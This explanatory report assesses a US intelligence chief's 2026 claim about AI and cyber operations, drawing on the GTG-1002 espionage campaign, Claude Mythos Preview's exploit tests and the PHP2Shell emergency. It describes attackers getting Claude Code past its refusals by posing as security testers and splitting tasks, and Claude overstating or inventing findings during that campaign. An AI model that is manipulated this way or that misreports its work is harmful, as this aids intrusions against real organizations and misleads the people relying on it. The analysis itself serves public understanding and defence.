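# Jay Clayton's November 2026 statement that AI raises the speed, scale and complexity of cyber operations

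## What Clayton said and what his words mean

In November 2026 Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence (DNI), said that artificial intelligence (AI) sharply increases the speed, scale and complexity of both offensive and defensive cyber operations. He also called AI "superintelligence" and said it is reshaping national security, the battlefield, trade, business, warfare and counterterrorism. Cyber operations are actions on computer systems or networks, meant either to spy, disrupt or steal (offensive) or to detect and block attacks and repair damage (defensive).

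Clayton had been DNI since August and had led the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, since October. Much of what he said in public in November concerned a run of computer outages, which he attributed to "maintenance and technical changes" at a House hearing on November 18 (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). Four days later, he connected AI with cybersecurity in a television interview with Jonathan Karl (ABC News, 2026, *'This Week' Transcript 11-22-26*). Asked about reports of a hack of the FBI's criminal database, he declined to give specifics. He said that cyber incidents have long been part of American life, and that the number reported to the FBI has risen from roughly 750,000 in 2020 to over a million now. He added that the country also has "a step change in technology that we're facing with superintelligence",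 along with exponentially growing computing power and a "dated digital infrastructure". On Fox News the same morning, he said that AI is giving malicious actors more powerful tools and warned that critical infrastructure (services such as power, water, banking and hospitals) will need upgrades (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*).

The FBI numbers give little support to the idea of a step change. If the current total is not far above a million, reports have grown steadily, by about a third in five or six years, or roughly 5 or 6 percent a year. The count also includes every reported incident, whatever tools the attacker used, so it cannot show how much AI contributed.

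The DNI heads the US intelligence agencies as a group and is the president's principal intelligence adviser. A DNI's public remark is not a formal intelligence assessment, which gives the agencies' judgment rather than one official's. When Clayton's predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard, presented the annual threat assessment in March, she told the House intelligence committee that her briefing did not represent her personal views (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). AI was a major theme of that assessment. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the DNI's office called AI a "defining technology" and noted its use in combat and its importance for economic competition. So the agencies had formally addressed these topics, at least in outline, eight months before Clayton brought up the battlefield and trade.

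### Superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program that no human can beat is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess, and neither is a model that only matches competent professionals in fifty fields. A system could also be better than any person at finding flaws in software without being superintelligent, so Clayton's claim about cyber operations does not depend on superintelligence existing.

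Clayton nonetheless used "superintelligence" for something the country faces now, and he most likely took the word from the name of his own task force. President Donald Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" in October after meeting the leaders of the country's largest AI companies, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. The force deals with AI policy in general, and Trump said that it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its name uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, including the AI that people already use. Clayton had led the force for about seven weeks when he spoke of superintelligence on ABC, and he used the word in the same loose way. This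 explanation is an inference from the order of events, though a fairly safe one.

Alternatively, he may have meant the word more or less literally, which would not have been eccentric in November 2026. Three days before the ABC interview, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts said superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The early date is based on the fact that AI is speeding up research. If that includes research on AI itself, a runaway loop could follow, in which each better system shortens the work needed to build the next.

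Expectations of AI progress used to be lower. Gizmodo's *Big tech says superintelligent AI is in sight* described an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which a panel of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and AI researchers gave a scenario of rapid progress a 23 percent chance. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days and weeks. The panel answered before the advances of 2026, so its figure is now of historical interest.

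"As soon as 2027" is the earliest date in the experts' range, and Clayton spoke before then. If he meant superintelligence in the usual sense, he was describing something the experts did not expect to exist yet. If he meant AI, his claim is about existing models and can be checked against attacks, repairs and test results.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits, patches and agents

Suppose a small online shop shows each customer's receipt at a web address ending in the order number. Its software checks that a visitor has logged in, but not that the order belongs to that visitor. A customer who changes 1041 to 1042 in the address bar sees a stranger's name, home address and purchases.

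The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An *exploit* is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Here it might be a ten-line script that requests every order number from 1 to 50,000 and saves the results. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, in this case by adding the check. It protects only systems whose owners install it. If a thousand shops run the same software and 400 owners ignore the update, the script still works on those 400.

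Attackers wrote scripts like that one, without AI, long before language models existed. Such a script does one thing, and it fails if the shop changes the format of its addresses. An *AI agent* is an AI model that plans a series of actions and carries them out using software tools, with little or no human direction at each step. Told only to obtain the shop's customer records, an agent could open an account, read through the pages, find the pattern in the addresses, write the script, run it, and rewrite it when it failed. The shop's owner could also have an agent find missing checks in the shop's code and add them. The two tasks require nearly the same skill, which is one reason to take seriously Clayton's point that AI changes both offense and defense.

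A case from October 2026 involved PHP, software that millions of websites run on. In a letter of November 17, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), senators told Clayton that AI had uncovered serious, decades-old vulnerabilities in PHP and that governments and companies had shut down their websites to patch them. *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages* (Price and Claman, 2026) reports an interview from the same day in which Clayton said that security patches after a PHP vulnerability had caused system outages, including one at the National Security Agency.

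### Speed, scale and complexity

Clayton used the word "sharply" but gave no figures for speed, scale or complexity. An investigator could, in principle, count something that corresponds to each.

*Speed* is the time from finding a flaw to using it or fixing it. By March 2026, three prominent people in the security business, Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos, had said in interviews for *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them, that exploit development was accelerating, and that most organizations were not prepared. The senators made a similar complaint in November, writing that even when a fix exists, testing and installing it across interconnected systems can take weeks or months.

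An invented example shows why that delay matters. Suppose an attacker and a software maker learn of a flaw on the same day. The attacker needs ten days to write an exploit, the maker needs ten days to write a patch, and customers need another thirty to install it. Attackers can then strike from day 10 to day 40. If AI cuts each ten-day job to one day, they can strike from day 1 to day 31, which is still a thirty-day window. If AI also doubles the number of flaws found, customers face twice as many such windows. AI can therefore speed up offense and defense equally, as Clayton said, and leave the public no safer or even worse off. Only faster installation shortens the window in this example, and installation depends on testing, staff and permission to switch systems off as well as on AI.

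*Scale*, on the attacking side, is the number of targets that one operator can reach. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026), a security commentary from April 2026, described an operator whose AI pipeline writes, tests and launches exploits against tens of thousands of targets while the operator is at lunch. These are "n-day" exploits, which use publicly known flaws, so the victims are often people who have not yet installed a patch. Ellis pointed out that the attacker's model doesn't need the approval that defenders usually need from a change advisory board, the committee that signs off on changes to a company's systems. Ellis's example is a Windows XP computer still running in an airport because nobody has updated the software that depends on it.

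The lunch break is an illustration, not a recorded attack. The argument also leaves out an advantage that defenders have. A software maker can search its code once and offer one patch to every customer, while an attacker has to break into each customer separately. For defense, scale means the number of systems that one security team can check and repair. It is an empirical question whether AI raises that number as quickly as it raises the number of systems an attacker can break into.

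Scale is also hard to measure. Attackers seldom reveal how many people they employ, so the best evidence comes from cases where investigators reconstruct what a single operator did. National totals are a poor substitute because Clayton's million incidents could reflect more criminals, more victims filing reports, or the same criminals using better tools, and only the last would be a change in scale.

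*Complexity* is the number of steps and techniques that an operation combines. Reading receipts from the online shop is a one-step attack. In a more complex one, the attacker might take an employee's email address from a receipt, send that employee a convincing message to obtain a password, use the password to get into the company's network, and move from there to the machine that holds the payment records. Each step depends on the one before and requires a somewhat different skill. Attackers could do all of this before AI, given time and a capable team. Clayton's claim would be supported by evidence that agents now carry out long chains of steps with little human help, or that people without the skills can launch operations that used to require them. These findings differ, because many more people could become able to mount the hardest operations without those operations becoming any more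 complex.

Defenders face a different kind of complexity because they must make sense of many events at once. The senators gave the example of major US banks, which have found unauthorized AI agents in customer accounts and sometimes cannot tell whether a customer sent the agent or whether it is "a rogue actor". A defensive AI system would have to distinguish between the two, which is harder than spotting a known piece of malicious code, because a bank cannot block every agent without turning away customers or admit them all without letting in thieves.

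### The wider claim

The remaining items on Clayton's list overlap. The battlefield is part of warfare, and national security includes both warfare and counterterrorism. The claim left to test is that AI is reshaping war, counterterrorism, trade and business.

"Reshaping" is a looser word than "increases". Armies, police forces and companies all use AI, but it reshapes their work only if it changes what they decide or what they can do, such as how quickly a military selects its targets or whether an agency uncovers a plot that its analysts would have missed. In trade, AI is an object of dispute as well as a tool. In the ABC interview, Karl also asked Clayton about a senator's charge that the commerce secretary had ignored warnings of AI chips being smuggled into China. If a government restricts the sale of such chips, AI has altered trade, even if no AI model was used to buy or sell anything.

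## November 2025 to June 2026: AI takes over steps of a cyberattack

A break-in at an organization's network usually has five stages. The intruder starts with reconnaissance, listing the machines and services that an outsider can reach, then looks for a flaw in one of them, and then writes an exploit for that flaw. Once inside, the intruder moves through the network, often by collecting passwords on the first machine and trying them on others. Finally, the intruder copies out the data.

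Automated tools for finding bugs are decades old, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*, but turning a bug into a working exploit remained slow, which held attackers back. People also had to read the tools' output and decide what to do next. AI took over much of that work in September 2025, when a model using standard tools did most of the work at every stage of a real espionage campaign. By April 2026, a newer model could find and exploit flaws in some of the most carefully checked software in the world, though its makers showed this in tests, not in an attack.

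### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed the espionage case in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days mapping it, banning accounts and warning the targets. It confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

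The human operators chose the targets. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so the operators posed as employees of security firms testing a client's defenses. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone. Software the group had built tracked progress and gave Claude the next task, sometimes over several days.

Claude then did most of the work. In one sequence Anthropic described, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing and testing an exploit, and using it to get in. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Later, Claude spent two to six hours logging in to a database with stolen credentials, copying its contents and sorting them by their value to an intelligence service, while a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to keep. Based on the longest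 human times and the shortest machine times, the person accounted for at most a seventh of the total time.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work across the campaign. People still decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. In a case Anthropic had found three months earlier, in June 2025, people had directed the operation throughout.

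Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work probably overstates its share of the whole operation. Anthropic inferred the figure from the pace and volume of requests to Claude, and it could see only what passed through Claude. The figure therefore excludes any hours that people spent elsewhere building the software, researching targets or studying the stolen files. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams, whose work is also missing from the estimate.

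Outsiders also have little evidence to check the account against. Anthropic named no victims, and its report contains no technical traces, such as network addresses or code samples, that would let other companies search their own records for the same intruder. MITRE, a nonprofit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists the campaign, but its entry closely follows Anthropic's description. MITRE is more cautious than Anthropic about who was responsible, and calls the group a "likely China nexus" actor.

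None of this casts much doubt on the central finding, because Anthropic had the records of what its model did. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests and carried out several operations per second, which no one at a keyboard could match.

The campaign gives mixed support to Clayton's point about complexity. An agent carried out a long chain of dependent steps with little help, which was new, but the individual steps were already familiar. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that professional testers use every day, such as network scanners and password crackers, and put its own effort into connecting them to Claude. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups might now be able to run large attacks. This inference is reasonable, but this case does not demonstrate it, since Anthropic described GTG-1002 as well-resourced and professionally coordinated.

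### How far the same staff can reach

The more of the work AI does, the more targets an attacking team can cover. Suppose a team has 400 working hours a week and each target takes 40 hours of human work. The team can cover ten targets a week. If AI does 80 percent of that work, each target takes eight hours of human work and the team can cover 50. At 90 percent, each target takes four hours and the team can cover 100.

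If AI does a share *a* of the human work on each target, people do the remaining 1 − *a*, so the same staff can cover 1/(1 − *a*) times as many targets.

| Share of human work done by AI | Targets per team, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The multiplier grows faster as the share approaches 100 percent, so the high end of Anthropic's estimate implies twice the reach of the low end, even though the two are close. By this formula, the people who attacked about 30 organizations in the campaign could have attacked only three to six without AI.

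This assumes that staff time is the only limit. An attacker may instead run out of money for computing, accounts that the AI company has not banned, or worthwhile targets. Thousands of automated requests are also easier to notice than a few careful ones, and GTG-1002's sustained activity eventually led to its detection.

The model's mistakes and a lower success rate reduce the multiplier further. If AI does 90 percent of the work but people spend another 10 percent checking its false reports, they are left with 20 percent, and the multiplier falls from ten to five. If a team attacks five times as many targets but succeeds half as often, it ends up with two and a half times as many victims.

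The formula also requires the share of human time that AI saves, but Anthropic measured the share of tactical work that Claude performed. Some of that work was running scanners, which a person can start in a moment, so handing it to Claude raised Claude's share without saving much human time. A multiplier of five to ten is therefore better read as an upper range for this campaign than as an estimate. Even a multiplier of two or three would be a large change in scale for one year.

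### The March 2026 threat assessment

On March 18, 2026, four months after Anthropic's report, Director of National Intelligence Gabbard presented the US Intelligence Community's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) to the Senate intelligence committee (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). The directors of the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA) appeared with her.

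The agencies' main judgment about cyber operations was that AI would make them faster, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Flags Expanding Missile, Cyber Threats to US in New Intelligence*. Defense One reported that Gabbard gave the senators an example from August 2025, when extortionists used "an AI tool" against governments, health care, emergency services and religious institutions in several countries. According to Kozlowskyj's (2026) summary in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, the agencies also saw AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as the main components of national power, and China as the leading competitor.

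A review in The National Interest (2026) gave the assessment's cyber analysis a strong grade but criticized it for hedging on specific operations then under way. The agencies had obvious reasons to be vague about such operations in an unclassified document, but as a result they endorsed the direction of Clayton's later claim without giving the public much evidence for it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

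Much stronger evidence about two of the five stages, finding flaws and writing exploits, came on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws nobody had known about, in every major operating system and web browser. This ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently; Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for it.

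The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and used a prompt of about a paragraph to ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each of the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a serious flaw. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel, each on a different file, reading the code, guessing at flaws and running the program to test the guesses. A final copy read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important.

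The oldest flaw found this way had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It was in the code that tracks which pieces of a message have arrived, and anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could have used it to crash the machine. The flaw depended on two mistakes, one normally harmless and the other normally impossible to trigger, so a reviewer had to see how they worked together. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings, or around $500 per finding if there were about 40.

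Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that nearly every major video service relies on. Researchers had tested FFmpeg heavily by "fuzzing", which means feeding a program millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes. Fuzzing missed it because the flaw appears only when a single video frame contains more than 65,000 slices. Real videos have a handful per frame, and random files almost never reach that number. A reader of the code can notice that a counter might overflow without needing a file that triggers it. The flaw was not very dangerous, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit.

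The exploits matter more to Clayton's claim than the flaws do. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, was good at finding bugs but poor at exploiting them. It found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, but turned them into a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and got partway in 29 more cases. If the number of attempts was about the same, the success rate rose from under 1 percent to tens of percent.

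A broader test gave a similar result. The researchers ran their models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash in each case from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached at most tier 3, and only once, while Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten separate, fully patched targets.

Opus 4.6 did so badly in 2026, though an older Claude model had written exploits for real attacks in September 2025, because its targets were harder. A company's website or internal service may have weaknesses that few people have looked for, and a well-known kind of weakness can be enough to get in. Browsers and operating systems have had years of expert review, and their makers have added layers of protection that an exploit must defeat one after another. In one test, Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities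 to break out of the protective barriers of both a web browser and the operating system.

Complexity here means many steps that depend on one another. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that chains of such steps had worried them more than the model's skill at finding flaws. More people also gained access to difficult attacks. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model one evening for a way to take control of a machine remotely, and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

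#### How far to trust the results

Anthropic was testing its own product and could describe only a small part of what it had found. It counted thousands of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, but software makers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of everything discovered, and publishing details of the rest would have helped attackers. The company published digital fingerprints of some of the withheld documents so that others could later check whether the documents had been altered. It promised to release them when the disclosure process ended, at most 135 days after reporting each flaw.

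The company also hired outside contractors to check the reports by hand. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of the 198 reports they checked, and a rating within one level of it in 98 percent. The figure of thousands assumes that the unchecked reports are about as good as those 198.

Mythos Preview sometimes failed. For example, it found a flaw in a program that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on shared computers, but could not turn the flaw into a working exploit. More importantly, the model in these tests usually had the source code and all the time it needed, and nobody was trying to stop it. An attacker inside a company's network has none of those advantages, so tests of whole simulated networks, such as those run by the UK AI Security Institute, are better evidence about such attacks.

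In the first month, a small team with one model found flaws far faster than people could confirm and fix them, and only a tiny share were patched. Carlini and colleagues expected models like this one to help defenders more in the long run, as fuzzing eventually did, but accepted that attackers might have the advantage in the short term.

Anthropic therefore did not release the model to the public. It gave access to companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software first. By April 21, more than 40 organizations had the model and the NSA was using it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect banks and power plants, did not have it.

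### Senator Warner and the classified systems

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the vice-chair of the Senate intelligence committee, told a hearing on June 11 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and that it took hours rather than weeks. He said his source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. The hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), was about innovation and affordability. Its four witnesses came from a technology trade association and three research organizations, and none of them spoke for the NSA.

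Warner was making an argument about policy. *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America*, a commentary by Virtual Uncle, gives a longer version of the quotation, in which he says "thank God it was Anthropic" and warns against relying on voluntary testing when the next company might have a less ethical chief executive. *The Economist* quoted the line about classified systems, and social media users soon presented it as news that the NSA had confirmed a breach.

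Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explained that the NSA had been testing its own networks, an exercise known as red-teaming, and had not been breached. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, said it would be a mistake to take the quotation literally and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions".

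On June 23, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account, which also appeared in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official confirmed that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, but added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

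A user of the technology forum Hacker News posted what appeared to be an update from *The Economist*, in which a US official said that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. According to the update, Rudd did speak of hours rather than weeks, but he was describing a red-team exercise. This account is third-hand, but it fits what the official told the Associated Press.

Warner was therefore describing break-ins, while the official was describing a list of vulnerabilities. Even the list is hard to interpret, because nobody has said publicly how many systems the NSA tested, how serious the flaws were, how much its staff helped the model or where in the networks the test began. The starting point matters because classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so a test that starts inside one skips the hardest part of a real attack. The commentator Virtual Uncle guessed that the NSA had used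 replicas of its networks.

The systems may also have had flaws that were easy to find. AI can help find bugs faster in old and custom-built systems that are hard to modernize, according to IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026). IANS's security advisers recommended dividing networks into separate zones and improving detection while longer-term upgrades go ahead. Dividing a network limits the damage from an undiscovered flaw, because an intruder who gets into one zone still has to find a way into the next.

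Some experts doubted that Mythos was special. In June, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, and more than 100 security specialists, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, signed a letter of protest. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons but "not uniquely good". Many of them used other models for the same work. They wanted the order lifted, so they had a reason to play down the danger. If they were right, Clayton's claim is stronger, because an ability that several models share is harder to contain than one that a single company controls.

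Warner's remaining claim is about speed. Mythos found some real weaknesses in sensitive government networks within hours, and if Rudd's comparison is accurate, the same work would otherwise have taken weeks. That fits the April test results but provides little information about the later stages of an intrusion.

### The Five Eyes warning

On June 22, the day before the official's correction, cybersecurity leaders from six agencies, including the NSA and CISA, signed a joint warning. The agencies belong to the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the leaders wrote that AI "accelerates the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats" and that frontier models would transform both offense and defense. In November, Clayton repeated this position in almost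 the same words, with "complexity" in place of "sophistication".

The agencies described the faster attacks in the present tense, but wrote that AI will help to improve defense "over time". They explained that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, which leaves less time to install a patch.

The agencies' best-known line was "The timeline is not years, it is months." The sentence before it predicts that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations, but the agencies did not say exactly what would happen within months. CyberScoop took them to mean that hacking abilities like those of the most advanced models would be broadly available to the public within the year, whatever AI companies did to restrict them. The agencies published no evidence with this forecast.

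The agencies told organizations to disconnect systems that do not need to be online, install patches faster, replace unsupported software, limit who has access, and rehearse for a breach. They admitted that this advice was familiar. It makes sense if AI mostly helps attackers do familiar things faster and to more victims, as GTG-1002 did with its open-source tools. It offers less protection against new flaws like those Mythos Preview found, because no patch exists for them yet. For such flaws, the agencies recommended several layers of defense and plans to contain a break-in quickly.

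## April to October 2026: defenders use AI to find and fix software flaws

The Five Eyes agencies expected AI to improve defense "over time". During 2026 it sped up the search for flaws, and researchers using AI could find a serious one within hours. Repairs still took weeks or months, because people had to agree on a fix, test it and get the owners of millions of systems to install it.

### How AI finds and repairs a flaw

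In the online shop whose software shows any logged-in customer any receipt, an AI agent reads the code and sees no check that the order belongs to the customer. The flaw is still a guess, since another part of the program might make that check. To test it, the agent sets up a private copy of the shop, creates two customers, logs in as one and requests the other's receipt. If the receipt appears, the flaw is confirmed, and the agent has a short script that demonstrates it.

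The agent then drafts a patch that adds the missing check and reruns the script, which should now fail. It must also make sure the patch breaks nothing else. The shop's staff may need to open any customer's receipt to handle refunds, and a patch that locks them out would stop refunds. The agent can run the shop's existing tests, but if none of them covers refunds, only a person who knows the business is likely to catch the mistake.

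The volunteers and contractors who handle security reports for PHP follow a similar routine, which Daubois (2026) described in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* a week before the PHP emergency of October. They run the script from each report on several operating systems, using versions of PHP that flag improper use of memory. An AI system traces the script through PHP's code, checks whether the claimed damage could happen, and groups reports that share a cause. A person then tries to reproduce the problem, decides how severe it is, and writes or reviews the patch.

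AI has also added to the team's work by making reports much easier to write. Between July 1 and October 14, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, did not describe a vulnerability or could not be reproduced. Daubois wrote that ruling out a false crash report takes as long as confirming a real bug, and the team still had a backlog.

AI can also help detect intruders. Detection software learns what normal activity on a network looks like and flags departures from it, such as an accountant's computer copying engineering files at 3 a.m. Suppose a network records 10 million events a day and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000. Staff then face 1,000 false alarms a day, plus two or three that a real intruder may have caused. An AI agent can check the records around each alarm and pass on the few that still seem suspicious, so the same staff can watch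 a larger network. But if the agent dismisses an alarm caused by a real intruder, the intruder stays in the network.

### Early access to strong models

In April, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI soon followed with a rival program, Daybreak. According to Techzine, Daybreak gave chosen researchers GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialized security model. One part of the program, Patch the Planet, helps maintainers of open-source software. Security engineers review the AI's findings before maintainers see them, then help write and test patches. OpenAI announced that the security firm Trail of Bits had committed its entire research organization to the first phase.

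OpenAI gave a sensible reason for this design: "Vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone." The US government had a similar aim when it created Golden Eagle, a clearinghouse for AI-found vulnerabilities, under an executive order President Trump issued in June. The clearinghouse is meant to get security gaps closed sooner, according to Claims Journal's *AI Risks Require Tougher Cyber Defenses, Top US Officials Warn* (2026).

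Counts of discovered flaws are easier to find than counts of fixed ones. In an article on Daybreak's expansion in June, The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, listed five exploitable vulnerabilities in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, ten in Apple's Safari and one in Firefox. In April, software makers had fully patched under 1 percent of the flaws Anthropic had discovered. Large companies can ship fixes in bulk, and Oracle's November 2026 update covered 652 flaws across its products. That total includes flaws people found without AI, and it does not show how many customers installed the update.

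PHP's security team had access to Mythos earlier in 2026 and later to the most restricted tier of Daybreak. Even with about the best tools available, the team published only one vulnerability a week, so its pace was probably not limited by access to models.

### The intelligence agencies' own networks

While Gabbard was still DNI, her office summarized a year of work on defending the networks of the agencies that Clayton now oversees. CyberScoop's *ODNI tackles AI, threat hunting, app cybersecurity in year-one tech review* reports that the office had expanded automated threat hunting, which means searching those networks for intruders who have already slipped past the defenses, without waiting for an alarm. The office had also developed a "zero-trust" strategy, under which a request for data is not trusted just because it comes from inside the network. A shared repository of approved apps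 lets one agency rely on another's security tests.

Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* described the work as a sign that AI was becoming a core part of how intelligence offices detect and respond to threats. The details support a more modest conclusion, because automated threat hunting need not involve AI and the office was still developing its policy framework and standards for using AI in cybersecurity. Neither outlet reported how many intrusions the hunting had uncovered. The NSA's test of its own networks with Mythos is better evidence that the agencies were using AI for defense, though nobody has said how many of the flaws it found have since been fixed.

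### The PHP emergency

On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws that security firms had nicknamed PHP2Shell. Under certain conditions, an attacker could use either flaw to run code on a web server without a password. One flaw involved PHP's limit on the memory each request may use. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that if a request hit that limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid.

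The senators who wrote to Clayton called the flaws decades-old. Scribner (2026) wrote in *Black October* that they were more than a decade old, and explained that AI helped researchers do the complex technical work needed to exploit them.

AI did not discover the memory-limit flaw, which PHP's developers had known about since an outside audit in 2024, Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The developers considered several fixes, but each risked breaking existing websites, creating new ways to crash PHP or forcing changes to many separately maintained extensions. The security team worked by consensus and knew of no way to take over a server with the flaw, so work on a fix stalled repeatedly. The foundation later called the delay "a structural failure", according to ABC News' *What to know about the AI-detected security hole* (2026).

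The security firm Calif ended the delay on August 11, 2026, when it reported how dangerous the problem was. It had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in an audit that OpenAI funded through Patch the Planet. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found the flaws independently some weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a Google model. Calif said that it had used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. If so, a skilled attacker could have done the same work, and Patch the Planet contributed money and coordination more than a better model.

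*How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the companies tried to keep the flaws secret until the patches were ready, because current models can write exploits so quickly. The flaws stayed secret for over two months, until rumors appeared on social media around October 19. Calif published a demonstration video by mistake, and copies circulated after it deleted the original. The PHP Foundation said that early on October 21 the security firm Chainguard released software containing the fix before anyone else could get it, which let attackers study the fix and work out the flaw. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since drawn up a five-stage plan for such cases, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

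#### Who was exposed

Many reports said the flaws affected 70 percent of all websites. That figure is PHP's share of the sites whose server-side language is known, and it includes sites whose setup may have made an attack hard. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, identified 22.6 million potentially vulnerable instances, according to Forlini's *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (2026). Greig cited a VirusTotal analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. One address can host many websites, which may explain part of the gap.

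About 758,000 of those addresses, or 15 percent, ran old versions that PHP's developers no longer fix. Only 85,000, under 2 percent, ran the newest releases available before the emergency. Researchers at Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. The PHP project has few people to help with this. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reported that it had one full-time staff member.

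Cybersecurity agencies in Britain and the European Union advised organizations to take their systems offline until they could patch them. Some Dutch and Finnish government agencies did so, as did Japanese banks and airlines, and the Internet Archive was briefly unavailable. Greig counted hundreds of websites offline on October 21. Some stayed down longer because their owners were waiting for the right patch or testing it.

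#### Whether attackers got there first

OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The known dates support this. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first recorded attempt to exploit them came on October 17, 67 days after Calif's report but two days before the rumors and four days before the patches. Whoever made the attempt had probably either found the flaws independently or heard about them from someone who knew.

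Cloudflare, which shields websites from attacks, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and millions by the following day. But German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said his staff had expected attackers to move much faster. A few attackers could also make millions of attempts. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 attacking addresses across its own network in five days, with a steady rate of about 130 new ones a day toward the end.

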